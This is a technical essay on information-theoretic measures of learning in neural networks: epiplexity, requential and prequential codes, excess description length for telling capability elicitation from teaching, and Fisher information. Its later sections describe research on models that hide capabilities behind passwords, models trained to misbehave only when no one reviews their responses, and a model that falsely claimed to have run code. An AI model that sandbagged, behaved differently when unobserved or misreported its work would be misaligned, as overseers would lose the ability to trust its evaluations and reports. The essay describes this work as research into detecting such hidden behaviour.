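$$|P_{\text{preq}}| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \big[\log_2 1/P_i(Z_i) - \log_2 1/P_M(Z_i)\big].$$

Here Z<sub>i</sub> is the batch of data at step *i*, P<sub>i</sub> is the model just before training on it, and P<sub>M</sub> is the final model. This quantity is the prequential regret. Pretraining usually goes through the data once, so the final model's loss is nearly the same on old and new text, and the regret is close to the EDL. The area is zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls at once. It can be large only if the loss falls substantially over a long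 period of training.

The time limit raises another objection to treating regret as the length of a model. Even if a program of the estimated length exists, it might take far longer to run than training took. The theorem of Yang and colleagues doesn't apply here, because it requires a model that fits its training labels almost perfectly, and a language model is far from doing so after one pass through its data.

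The other estimator, requential coding, gives an actual code for a model. Qiu and colleagues described it in full in July 2026. The sender trains a teacher model on real data, and the sender and receiver each have a copy of the same untrained student model. At each step, the student generates a sequence of candidate batches using random numbers that both sides share. The sender accepts one candidate, using a rule that gives accepted batches the same distribution as batches sampled from the teacher, and transmits only its position in the sequence. The receiver regenerates that batch, and both sides train their copies of the student on it.

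Suppose the student expects heads with probability 1/4 and the teacher with probability 1/2. The sender can accept every candidate that is heads and a third of those that are tails, which makes the two equally common among accepted candidates. Encoding a particular toss from the teacher with the student's predictions would take 1.21 bits on average. Sending the positions of accepted candidates takes about 0.21 bits per toss when a message covers many tosses. This is the divergence between the two models, and the total length is approximately

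$$|P_{\text{req}}| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \mathrm{KL}(P_i^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, P_i^{\text{student}}).$$

When the student already agrees with the teacher, encoding a batch takes almost no bits, even if its text is unpredictable. Finding an acceptable candidate could take about 2<sup>KL</sup> attempts, which is infeasible for large batches. Researchers therefore measure the length by drawing each batch directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences, without sending anything.

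The area estimate requires no extra training if a developer has kept the loss curve. Training a teacher and a student together takes about 2.33 times as much arithmetic as ordinary training. If the teacher's checkpoints were saved, training the student still takes about 1.33 times as much as ordinary training. Generating text is slow, so Finzi and colleagues put the actual slowdown at 2 to 10 times. Measuring the epiplexity of a dataset, rather than the code length of one model, also requires searching for the best network at each compute budget. For each automaton rule, Finzi and colleagues trained networks of 30 different shapes.

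The area estimate is typically several times larger than the requential one. It is roughly what requential coding would give if the teacher were the finished model from the start, while the student was still untrained. A teacher that improves alongside the student stays closer to it, so the code needs fewer bits. Finzi and colleagues found that the two estimates ranked datasets similarly in their experiments, particularly when the datasets were of the same kind, but they say this isn't guaranteed elsewhere.

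A requential code is valid without the training data, so its length can be used in the generalization bound that did not apply to Blier and Ollivier's code. For a model with 247 million parameters trained on text, Qiu and colleagues' version of the bound limits the gap between training and test loss to about 0.38 bits per character. The bound applies to the student, though, and developers usually want to assess the teacher. Qiu and colleagues also shortened the code, without hurting performance, by averaging the teacher's recent weights and by periodically restarting the teacher from the student. They expect better choices of teacher to shorten it further, so part of any reported length reflects the coding method.

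Even a valid code gives an upper bound only on the total description length. It does not bound epiplexity, because a program with a shorter total could be either longer or shorter than the network found so far.

### Text, images and chess games

Finzi and colleagues used requential coding to compare three datasets of 5 billion tokens each: web text, chess games and small grayscale images. The networks had up to 160 million parameters. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images had the most information in total, but over 99 percent of it was random detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Qiu and colleagues also found more structure in text than in images, and little in random or endlessly repeating strings.

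For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues used published scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and the number of training tokens. In such a law the part of the loss due to limited data is (D₀/D)<sup>β</sup>, where D is the number of training tokens and D₀ and β are constants for each kind of data. When compute is plentiful, the area estimate for a dataset of D tokens approaches

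$$S_\infty = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\, D_0^{\beta}\, D^{1-\beta}.$$

With their constants, a trillion tokens of text contain about 90 billion bits of structure, or 11 gigabytes, which is about 3 percent of the total description. A trillion tokens of 32-by-32-pixel images contain about 5 billion bits, or about 14 billion if the tokens are learned codewords in a grid of the same size instead of pixels. Differences per token between kinds of data therefore partly reflect how the data is split into tokens.

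Finzi and colleagues suggest that the ranking explains why pretraining on text helps with tasks as remote as controlling robots, while pretraining on images transfers less widely. The ranking fits this explanation, but text and images differ in many other ways. The chess experiments are better controlled because only the order of the data changes. Order doesn't affect the total information in classical information theory, but it can matter a lot to an observer with limited time, since multiplying two primes is much easier than recovering them from their product.

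One set of models was trained on the moves of each game followed by the final position, and another set on the position followed by the moves. A simple procedure can compute the position from the moves, but inferring plausible moves from the final position requires a better understanding of the board. The position-first data had higher entropy and higher epiplexity. The difference disappeared at small compute budgets, where the models probably learned only surface statistics.

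They then fine-tuned 10-million-parameter models from both sets on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. The two models did equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the position-first model was clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. Some of that advantage could come from familiarity with the format, because each example in the judging task begins with a position, as the position-first training data did.

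The other comparison uses Jiang and colleagues' 2025 method for selecting pretraining data, which favors sources on which the loss is falling fastest. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 125 billion tokens selected this way, had a higher estimated epiplexity than one trained on the usual mixture. It also did better on seven tasks and on two other collections of text. The higher estimate is expected, because choosing data on which the loss falls fast tends to enlarge the area under the loss curve. The evidence that epiplexity is associated with performance on unfamiliar tasks consists mainly of two comparisons between pairs of training methods, one of which shows no difference on one of its two tasks.

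### A cheaper approximation

Neither estimator is cheap enough to serve as an objective that a network maximizes during training. Zhang and Levin (2026) proposed a formula for this, which Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) analyze in *Compositional Objectives*. A fixed network with random weights converts each image into a set of features. A regression then finds the linear map W that best predicts the trainable network's representation of the image from those features, with a penalty on large coefficients. The score is

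$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \log_2\big(1 + \eta\, s_j(W)^2\big),$$

where the singular values s<sub>j</sub> measure how strongly W acts in each independent direction and η sets the resolution. A single batch of images is enough to calculate it. But the score describes a linear map between two sets of features, which is much less than the shortest program for a dataset.

If the total strength of W is fixed, the score is highest when W acts equally in all directions. Vivekananda and colleagues prove that two representations can have identical scores even though one allows perfect classification and the other allows only guessing. They also trained networks on ImageNet without labels and then fitted linear classifiers to the representations. Accuracy was 3.2 percent when the random network received whole images and 7.0 percent when it received partly masked ones. A different objective cut the error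 in predicting the representations by 84 percent, compared with 19 percent for the masked version, but accuracy was only 3.3 percent. These accuracies are all low, so the experiment provides little evidence about strong models. It does show that a representation can score highly, or be easy to predict, without being useful for a task.

### Epiplexity as a monitor of capability

Epiplexity is a property of a dataset and a compute budget, while a monitor has to assess a particular model. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) calls it a static quantity, which describes how much structure is available in principle but not what it takes to learn it in finite time. The code length of a checkpoint is closer to what a monitor needs, but it doesn't consistently rise with ability. Qiu and colleagues found that larger models, over a hundredfold range of sizes, reach the same loss with shorter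 requential codes. Ensembles also needed fewer bits than one model. In the scaling-law formula, data on which the loss falls more slowly have higher epiplexity. A better architecture or training method could therefore lower the number while the model's abilities stayed the same or improved.

An experiment with rule 54 shows such a drop. Some networks predicted the automaton's state after 64 updates directly, while others first wrote out intermediate states, four updates apart. At low compute budgets the direct networks gave the shorter description, and epiplexity mostly rose with compute as they learned more about the moving patterns and their collisions. Above a certain budget the step-by-step networks gave the shorter description, and the measured epiplexity fell abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had learned to apply the simple rule itself, and they consider such cases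 uncommon in natural data. Still, an alarm that went off only when epiplexity rose would have missed the step-by-step networks' improvement.

When training follows a smooth scaling law, a developer could forecast the estimate from the compute budget. With typical constants for text and a limited budget, epiplexity grows as compute to the power 0.19, so ten times the compute increases it by about half. The area estimate adds no information beyond what is already in the loss curve.

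A dangerous skill that took a million bits to describe would also be too small to notice in the total, since it would be about one part in 90,000 of the structure in a trillion tokens of text. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes epiplexity as a description length from a version based on mutual information, which measures how much information an agent's internal state carries about a specified hidden feature of its environment. Experimenters could use that version to measure learning about one subject, but only in benchmarks where they have access to the hidden feature. Elsewhere, the paper uses description length instead.

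Both estimators also need records of training. An outside auditor who receives only the finished weights has neither a loss curve nor a series of teacher checkpoints. Using a requential code to verify unlearning is harder still, because the code includes everything the student was taught, even what it later forgot. Qiu and colleagues point out that the code length only grows with training. If a developer trained a model further to remove knowledge, the code would get longer even if the removal succeeded.

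## Telling whether fine-tuning elicits a capability or teaches one

Epiplexity and requential codelengths measure everything a model has learned, but evaluators usually want to measure one skill. Suppose two language models both score 25 percent on a four-option test of that skill, no better than guessing. Fine-tuning on ten worked examples raises one model's score to 80 percent, while the other needs thousands of examples to reach that score. The original test scores don't show that anyone who can write ten examples could unlock the skill in the first model.

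For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues deliberately hid capabilities by training models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Capabilities are also hidden by accident. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues note that people have brought out latent capabilities in numerous models, sometimes long after release.

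In January 2026, Donoway and colleagues proposed excess description length (EDL) as a way to tell whether fine-tuning elicits a capability the model already has or teaches one it lacks. They expect elicitation to draw far fewer bits from the training examples than teaching does, even if the models in both cases start and finish with the same scores.

### Computing EDL from a training log

EDL, the prequential codelength minus *n* times the final test loss, is a sum over the *n* training examples:

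$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\big],$$

where ℓ is the loss on a label just before the model trains on it and θ* stands for the final weights. Each term is the number of extra bits that a label cost because the model had not finished learning.

To calculate it, a developer needs the log of an ordinary fine-tuning run and a test set from the same source as the training data. The log must record each batch's average loss during the first pass through the data, before the model trains on that batch. The codelength is the sum of each batch's average loss times its number of labels. Later passes add nothing to it, because the receiver already has the labels. The developer then measures the final model's average test loss, multiplies it by *n* and subtracts the result from the codelength.

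EDL depends on the whole training run, so Donoway and colleagues advise keeping the training algorithm fixed when comparing models or tasks. Even the batch size matters, because the model encodes all the labels in a batch with the same weights. If one batch holds the whole training set, EDL is *n* times the drop in loss.

Since the model encodes each example before training on it, the expected cost is the model's population loss, meaning its average loss over everything the source could produce. On average, then,

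$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{EDL}] = n\,\big(\bar{L} - \mathbb{E}[L(\theta^*)]\big),$$

where L̄ is the population loss averaged over the first pass. If no update raises the population loss in expectation, the final model is at least as good as the average model along the way, and the expected EDL can't be negative. EDL also never exceeds surplus description length (SDL), which subtracts the best attainable loss instead, because the final model can't do better than that. In a single run, sampling error can break either rule slightly.

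The same equation splits the total improvement into two parts:

$$L(\theta_0) - \mathbb{E}[L(\theta^*)] = \big(L(\theta_0) - \bar{L}\big) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{EDL}]}{n}.$$

Donoway and colleagues describe EDL as an upper bound on the improvement in expected loss, but under their own condition EDL per example is a lower bound, because the rest of the improvement can't be negative. A model that improves after a handful of examples has an average loss close to its final loss, so it can improve a great deal with almost no EDL per example.

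### Two runs with equal starting and final losses

In an invented example, two models, only one of which already had the skill, answer four-option questions. Both start at 2 bits per answer, the loss from random guessing, and reach a test loss of 0.5 bits after several passes through 1,000 examples. The table also includes separate runs on smaller training sets, and gives all codelengths and losses in bits.

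| Training examples | Elicited: codelength | Elicited: test loss | Elicited: EDL per example | Taught: codelength | Taught: test loss | Taught: EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 20 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 100 | 74 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 200 | 1.7 | 0.30 |
| 400 | 224 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 650 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 524 | 0.5 | 0.024 | 1,190 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

With 1,000 examples the final losses are identical, but the EDL is 24 bits for the elicited model and 690 bits for the taught one. The elicited model reaches 24 bits within 100 examples and gains nothing from the rest, so its EDL per example keeps falling. Training on ten examples doesn't help the taught model with new questions. Its EDL per example rises as larger training sets teach it more of the skill, and would fall only once further examples became redundant. Donoway and colleagues take a steady fall in EDL per example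 as a sign of elicitation and an initial rise as a sign of teaching.

The elicited model's EDL is hard to measure on large training sets. At 1,000 examples it is 524 − 500 = 24 bits, so an error of 0.02 bits per example in the test loss would change it by 20 bits. Repeated runs on small training sets would give a more reliable figure.

### Toy models of the two signatures

Donoway and colleagues explain these curves with simple mathematical models. One of them represents a skill that consists of many separate pieces. A task covers K concepts, each example concerns one of them at random, and seeing a concept once lowers the loss on it by Δ bits. The expected EDL is then approximately

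$$K\Delta\,\big[1 - (1+u)\,e^{-u}\big], \qquad u = n/K.$$

With 1,000 concepts and a saving of 2 bits on each, 100 examples give an EDL of only about 9 bits, because nine in ten test questions still concern concepts the model hasn't seen. Ten thousand examples give nearly all of the 2,000 bits. EDL per example peaks at about 1.79K examples, or roughly 1,800 here. (The accompanying proposition has EDL accelerating as *n* approaches K ln K, about 6,900 here, but in the formula growth slows once *n* passes K.)

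Elicitation may only require choosing among things the model can already do. Given the numbers 3 and 4, for instance, a model might add them, multiply them or report the larger. Suppose it gives eight such rules equal probability and each leads to a different answer. The label 7 then takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to encode and shows that the rule is addition. Later answers take no bits, so the EDL is 3 bits.

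Donoway and colleagues go further, stating that a label with *k* possible values can settle a choice among *m* equally likely rules, adding log₂ *k* bits to the EDL while improving predictions by log₂ *m* bits, which may be more. But their proposition requires exactly one rule to fit the observed label and the same number of rules to predict each possible label. Both conditions can hold only if *m* equals *k*. If just one rule in 1,024 predicts "yes" and the label is "yes", encoding that label takes 10 bits, not one. The equation for expected EDL also rules out a discrepancy on average, because with a single training example L̄ is the starting loss, so the expected EDL equals the expected drop in loss per question.

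A label can still save far more bits over many questions than it takes to encode. If a one-bit label decides between two opposite rules, learning it saves one bit on every later question. Over a million questions, that saves a million bits, but EDL counts the label's bit only once.

EDL also weights each kind of question by how often it occurs. A rule that saves 5 bits on one question in 1,000 improves the average loss by only 0.005 bits, so both the training and the test examples need to require the skill being measured.

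Teaching can look like elicitation when the model also has to learn an answer format. Suppose every answer includes a fixed phrase that takes 3 bits to encode at first, and the model learns it steadily over 20 examples. The content takes 2 bits to encode at first, and the model needs 10,000 examples to learn it. EDL per example is about 1.5 bits at 20 examples, falls to 0.11 at 550 and rises to 1.0 at 10,000. A developer who stopped at 550 examples would see mostly a falling curve and conclude that the model already had the skill. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself or teaching the format beforehand.

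The remaining toy model uses random labels. As in the earlier example of 1,000 random labels in four categories, the EDL is zero only if the final model gives every category equal probability on new inputs. A network that has memorized its training labels is often overconfident on new inputs. If it gives one arbitrary category a probability of 97 percent and the others 1 percent each, it is right a quarter of the time and its test loss is about 5 bits per label. The first pass takes about 2,000 bits, and subtracting about 5,000 bits of test loss for the 1,000 labels gives an EDL of about −3,000 bits.

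Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL can be negative when training continues long after test performance peaks, and they interpret this as damage to generalization. But their proof for random labels relies on the theorem that expected EDL is non-negative, and a network trained this long violates the theorem's condition. Stopping at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss largely avoids the problem. However, an evaluator who has only an overtrained model could get a low or negative EDL even if fine-tuning had taught it a lot, because overconfidence can cancel out the bits it gained.

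### How little it takes to elicit a skill

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper by the EDL researchers and others, compares full fine-tuning with training only a small, randomly chosen set of each model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50 percent of the performance gap between the pretrained and fully fine-tuned models, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 percent. An S-shaped (logistic) curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered across tasks, model sizes and model families.

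At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. That seems too little to contain a complex skill, so most of the skill must already be in the pretrained weights. Some of the early gain might come from learning the answer format, though, which also takes few bits.

*Bits That Count* (2026) reports EDL measurements on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. For comparable performance, elicitation required orders of magnitude less information than teaching, and often only a few bits from a single example. Donoway and colleagues summarize experiments on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a smaller model, TinyStories-1B. As the dataset grew, EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation but rose at first in teaching. When the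 researchers shuffled the labels, EDL dropped to nearly zero, so overconfidence does not seem to have been a serious problem in their runs.

These comparisons would be circular if the researchers had used EDL itself to decide which capabilities were latent. In one experiment, they avoided this by first teaching the models a skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, and then measuring EDL on a task that required it. The curve changed from the teaching signature to the elicitation signature, and the information needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This is the best evidence that EDL depends on what a model can already do. But a skill that researchers have just taught may be easier to elicit than one that a model picked up from scattered text in pretraining, or one that a developer has tried to suppress.

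Other work suggests that elicitation and teaching differ only in degree. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes fine-tuning a language model on medical terms paired with their identifiers. The strongest predictor of how quickly the model learned a pair was whether it already partly knew that pair before fine-tuning but could not reliably produce it. Accuracy alone misses this partial knowledge because it counts a weak association as a failure.

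*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) proposes a rival measure, the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score on a task. When the program can use a pretrained model, a few kilobytes can be enough for strong performance in mathematics, translation or instruction following. Programs using checkpoints from pretraining often had to be megabytes to gigabytes long, but after post-training (the fine-tuning that follows pretraining), less than a kilobyte was enough. So a capability can be within reach of a pretrained model and still take many bits to elicit.

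### Bits per trainable parameter

Researchers can also use EDL to study how large an adapter a task requires. The most common kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that modify their effect. Donoway and colleagues report that adapters perform much worse than full fine-tuning when EDL per trainable parameter exceeds a threshold, which is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching.

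This means a task needing fewer bits doesn't always need fewer parameters, so the number of parameters needed to bring out a skill is a poor substitute for the number of bits. In the invented example, the taught model's 690 bits would require at most about 690 parameters, while the elicited model's 24 bits would require between 240 and 2,400.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a set of 2,048. A uniform code takes 704 bits per sequence, so any saving must come from information stored about that particular sequence. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Adapters of about the same size stored 3.06 bits per parameter in the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and 2.03 in the attention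 layers, which combine information from different tokens. Measurements after 16,000 training steps were 14 to 34 percent lower than those after 256,000.

The teaching threshold is of the same order of magnitude as these limits, so teaching may fail because adapters run out of storage. The elicitation threshold is at least 20 times lower, so storage can't be the constraint on elicitation. A small adapter might instead be unable to produce the necessary change in the model's behavior, even when that change takes few bits to describe. Donoway and colleagues leave open the theoretical basis of the thresholds.

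Tan and colleagues' measurements also complicate the use of random data as a control. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-0.5B needed an average of 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence, 364 more than a uniform code, because its predictions were fitted to ordinary text. Fine-tuning could remove this excess from every new sequence just by making the predictions uniform. The saving would count toward EDL, although the model would have learned only that the tokens were random.

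### Reinforcement learning and hidden behaviors

The amount of training needed to bring out a skill also depends on the method. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 parameters (26 bytes) of Qwen2.5-7B. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, raised accuracy on the GSM8K benchmark of math word problems from 76 to 91 percent. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions reached only 83 percent with the same number of parameters. They suggest that a worked solution contains many details irrelevant to correctness. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, all of it about correctness.

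The size of the gain is uncertain. Morris and colleagues also list an accuracy of 88.2 percent for the same model before fine-tuning, from another group's evaluation, so much of the improvement from 76 percent may come from the prompt or the answer format. They note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

Tan and colleagues trained models on three-digit addition with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at each question. At equal accuracy, supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples. It also stored 92 percent of the bits in two-digit secrets planted in the training data, while GRPO stored none. The current theory of EDL covers only supervised fine-tuning, so EDL could make a skill look harder to unlock than it would be with reinforcement learning.

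Kane, Jiao and colleagues, including Donoway, applied a similar idea in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) to behaviors that a model can produce but rarely does. They trained five models to misbehave, for example by leaving out warnings about obvious dangers, only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the responses. Five control models always behaved well. Ten kinds of prompting attack brought out the bad behavior at indistinguishable rates in the two groups.

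They then fine-tuned each model on 450 blatant examples of the behavior, without the triggering prompt, updating only a random 5 percent of the trainable parameters. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behavior then showed it more than its control did. Training too few parameters had little effect on either model, and training too many taught both the behavior. The best fraction was usually between 3 and 10 percent, but for one behavior, leaving tasks unfinished, it was between 10 and 50 percent.

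The method also worked on a hidden behavior that nobody had planted. In an extensive prompt search, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claimed to have run code that it had not run, but it never lashed out in anger or recommended hard drugs. Fine-tuning 5 percent of the adapter's parameters on such false claims had 64 percent of the effect of training the whole adapter. Fine-tuning the same share on either of the other two behaviors had no effect.

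Kane and colleagues compared scores after training, not EDL, so it is unclear whether EDL would have distinguished the same models. But a developer who looks only at the result of full fine-tuning could miss such a difference. An auditor also needs examples of the suspected behavior. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behavior.

### Using EDL before a release

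Accuracy after extensive fine-tuning shows how good a model can become at a dangerous task. EDL estimates how much information someone would have to supply to get it there. The two models in the invented example reach the same final loss, but one needs 24 bits and the other 690. A plot of test accuracy against the number of examples would reveal much of this difference and is easier to explain. But EDL also captures improvements in the predicted probabilities that are too small to change an answer, and developers can compare it with an adapter's capacity.

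A low EDL does not prove that the capability was present before fine-tuning, because the skill might simply be easy to learn. Almost any language model could learn to answer "yes" whenever a text contains a number, even if it had never done so before. The distinction hardly matters for misuse, since the skill is easy to obtain either way. It matters when a developer claims to have removed a capability and an evaluator wants to know whether the model relearns it quickly because traces remain. The evaluator could get evidence on this by running the same fine-tuning on a comparable model that was never trained on the relevant data. If that model's EDL is also low, the original model's low EDL is not evidence of traces.

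A high EDL is weaker evidence of safety than a low EDL is of danger. A run that reaches a high score with ten examples shows that ten are enough, but a run that needs 1,000 doesn't show that 1,000 are necessary, because another learning rate, a smaller set of trainable parameters or reinforcement learning might need far fewer. Kane and colleagues note that a small amount of fine-tuning was enough to reveal the hidden capabilities of password-locked models. A developer who finds that similarly little fine-tuning is enough before releasing a model's weights should assess the risks as if users already had the fine-tuned version.

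## Fisher information as a measure of information in the weights

EDL measures only the information that one training run adds to a model. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, proposed a measure of all the information in the final weights. It requires only the weights and the data, not a loss curve. The idea is to add random noise to the weights and find how much can be added before the training loss rises. The more precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low, the more information they contain.

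The calculation uses the two terms of Hinton and van Camp's variational code. With P for the prior over the weights and Q for the distribution of the noisy weights, the cost of Q is

$$C_\beta = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim Q}[L(w)] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P),$$

where L is the total training loss in nats. More noise usually raises the first term and lowers the second. The information in the weights is KL(Q‖P) for the Q with the lowest cost. The number β sets the exchange rate, meaning how many nats of extra loss are acceptable for each nat saved on the weights. With β = 1 the cost is the length of the variational code, but here the network trains in the ordinary way, and the noise enters only afterwards, as a measuring instrument.

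### The Gaussian case

Suppose P gives each of the *k* weights an independent Gaussian distribution with mean zero and width λ, and Q is a Gaussian centered on the trained weights *w*\* with covariance Σ. Near a minimum the loss is roughly quadratic, so noise raises it by ½ tr(HΣ) on average, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The divergence between the two Gaussians is

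$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \tfrac12\Big[\tfrac{\|w^*\|^2}{\lambda^2} + \tfrac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{\lambda^2} + k\ln\lambda^2 - \ln|\Sigma| - k\Big].$$

Setting the derivative of the cost with respect to Σ to zero gives the best noise, and substituting it back gives the information:

$$\Sigma^* = \beta\Big(H + \tfrac{\beta}{\lambda^2}I\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12 \ln\Big|I + \tfrac{\lambda^2}{\beta}H\Big| + \tfrac12\Big[\tfrac{\|w^*\|^2}{\lambda^2} + \tfrac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^*}{\lambda^2} - k\Big].$$

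(Achille and colleagues have β/2 where these formulas have β, because their derivation drops the ½ from the quadratic approximation.)

The Fisher information matrix F measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to its weights. A small change δ in the weights changes the predictions by a divergence of about ½ δᵀFδ per example. If the network predicts nearly all of its N training labels correctly, H is close to NF. With a wide prior, the information in the weights is then half the log-determinant of F, plus (k/2) ln(Nλ²/β) and the smaller terms in the brackets.

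In an invented example, two weights affect the output independently, and both have a trained value of 0.5. Moving the more sensitive one by 0.01 raises the total loss by 0.5 nats, while moving the other by the same amount raises it by 0.00005 nats.

| | Sensitive weight | Insensitive weight |
|---|---|---|
| Second derivative of the loss | 10,000 | 1 |
| Width of the best noise (λ = 1, β = 1) | 0.01 | 0.71 |
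| Information (λ = 1, β = 1) | 6.1 bits | 0.3 bits |
| Information with a wider prior (λ = 10, β = 1) | 9.2 bits | 2.6 bits |
| Information with more tolerance (λ = 1, β = 100) | 2.8 bits | 0.2 bits |

The two weights together hold about 6 bits under the narrow prior and about 12 under the wide one. In a network with a million weights, a prior ten times as wide could add more than three million bits. The difference between the two weights is more stable, at 5.8 bits with the narrow prior and 6.6 with the wide one. Comparisons under one fixed prior are therefore more informative than totals. Achille and colleagues accept this. They compare choosing the distributions to choosing a unit, and say that how the information changes with β matters more than any single value.

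The determinant also accounts for weights that work together. If only the sum of two weights affects the output, noise that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount does no harm. The determinant of F is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so only the prior keeps the information finite. (The local learning coefficient is a measure built around such free directions.)

### Kolmogorov, Shannon and Fisher as special cases

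*The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (Achille, Paolini and colleagues, 2019) shows that the same definition yields three classical quantities. One is the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights. The information equals it, up to a constant, when there is no noise and the prior probability of a set of weights falls exponentially with the length of the shortest program that prints it.

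Shannon's mutual information needs a distribution over possible training sets. If the prior is the average of Q over all of them, the expected information equals the mutual information between the weights and the dataset. Any other prior adds its divergence from that average, so this one gives the smallest expected value. It also gives the tightest version of a standard bound on test error, the PAC-Bayes bound, in which less information in the weights means a stronger guarantee. But developers normally have one training set and no distribution over others. The wide Gaussian prior, which leads to the Fisher matrix, is the practical choice. (In the CIFAR-10 comparison with prequential regret, an estimate of the information in the weights was only weakly correlated with the generalization gap.)

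Achille and colleagues compared the Shannon and Gaussian values in a toy model with a single weight, trained to estimate the mean of 100 numbers. Smaller training batches lowered both kinds of information. The Shannon value was about 4 nats, while the best Gaussian prior gave 4,000 to 5,000. The Gaussian value has to be larger, but this figure is hard to accept for one weight, because it would mean that training had fixed the weight to more than 1,700 decimal places.

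Varying β gives a more convincing result. Achille, Paolini and colleagues trained convolutional networks to minimize the cost C<sub>β</sub> at many values of β. At high values the networks performed at chance, and below some critical value they abruptly began to fit the labels. MNIST, an easy dataset, had a much higher critical value than CIFAR-100. Sets of 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 random labels had the lowest critical values, which were about the same for all three sizes. The critical value thus distinguished real labels from random ones regardless of the size of the dataset, though finding it requires further training at each β.

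### Fisher information during training

In a small network, Fisher information grew with learning. Achille and colleagues trained a three-layer network to separate two classes of points in a plane, and could compute its entire Fisher matrix. The matrix's log-determinant rose as the boundary between the classes became more complex, with small bumps as the network learned new features. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, they used the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, which takes much less computation. Networks trained on fewer of the ten classes ended with a lower trace, but they also had fewer images to learn from, so the number of classes may not fully explain the difference.

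The trace is not a number of bits. In the two-weight example, it is proportional to 10,001, and nearly all of that comes from the sensitive weight. The log-determinant, by contrast, would rise by the same amount if either weight became twice as sensitive.

Earlier work had found that Fisher information can also fall. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) first trained networks on CIFAR-10 images that they had blurred by shrinking them to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging them again. After a set number of epochs (passes through the data), they switched to sharp images for another 160. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the networks never fully recovered, and their final error was up to three times as high. Blurring the images for 40 epochs did the most damage around epoch 30 and almost none late in training. Temporarily turning the images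 upside down had no lasting effect. The researchers called the vulnerable stage a critical learning period, by analogy with children whose sight never fully develops if a cataract is removed too late.

In networks that saw only sharp images, the Fisher trace rose steeply during this stage and then fell, while test accuracy kept improving slightly. An approximate log-determinant of the Fisher matrix did the same. Achille and colleagues interpret the fall as the loss of redundant connections and irrelevant detail. The network's growing confidence could also contribute to the fall. With two classes, the Fisher information about the network's output score is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the predicted class. It drops from 0.09 to 0.001 as *p* rises from 0.9 to 0.999, even if every prediction was already correct.

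The networks that started on blurred images are a worse problem for capability monitoring. The trace of their Fisher information stayed well above normal after the blur ended, although they classified less accurately. Achille and colleagues suggest that the blur had forced them to memorize labels image by image. A monitor that used Fisher information to measure ability would have ranked these networks above normally trained ones.

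In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2024) later found critical periods in networks with no nonlinear units. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) attributes them to a winner-take-all process, in which one half of the network compensates for a defect in the other. Critical periods may therefore depend more on which part of a network learns first than on the total information in its weights.

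### A distance between tasks

Achille, Paolini and colleagues also use the information in the weights to estimate how far a solution to one task is from a solution to another. In the Kolmogorov version, the distance is the length of the shortest program that turns a good model of the first task into a good model of the second. The computable version is a subtraction:

$$d(D_1 \to D_2) = I(D_1 \text{ and } D_2) - I(D_1),$$

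where *I* is the least information with which the weights can solve the given tasks at the chosen β. Suppose that recognizing digits takes 700 bits, letters 900, and both together 1,000. The distance from digits to letters is then 300 bits, and from letters to digits 100. The asymmetry is deliberate, because a network trained on a hard task usually adapts easily to a simpler one.

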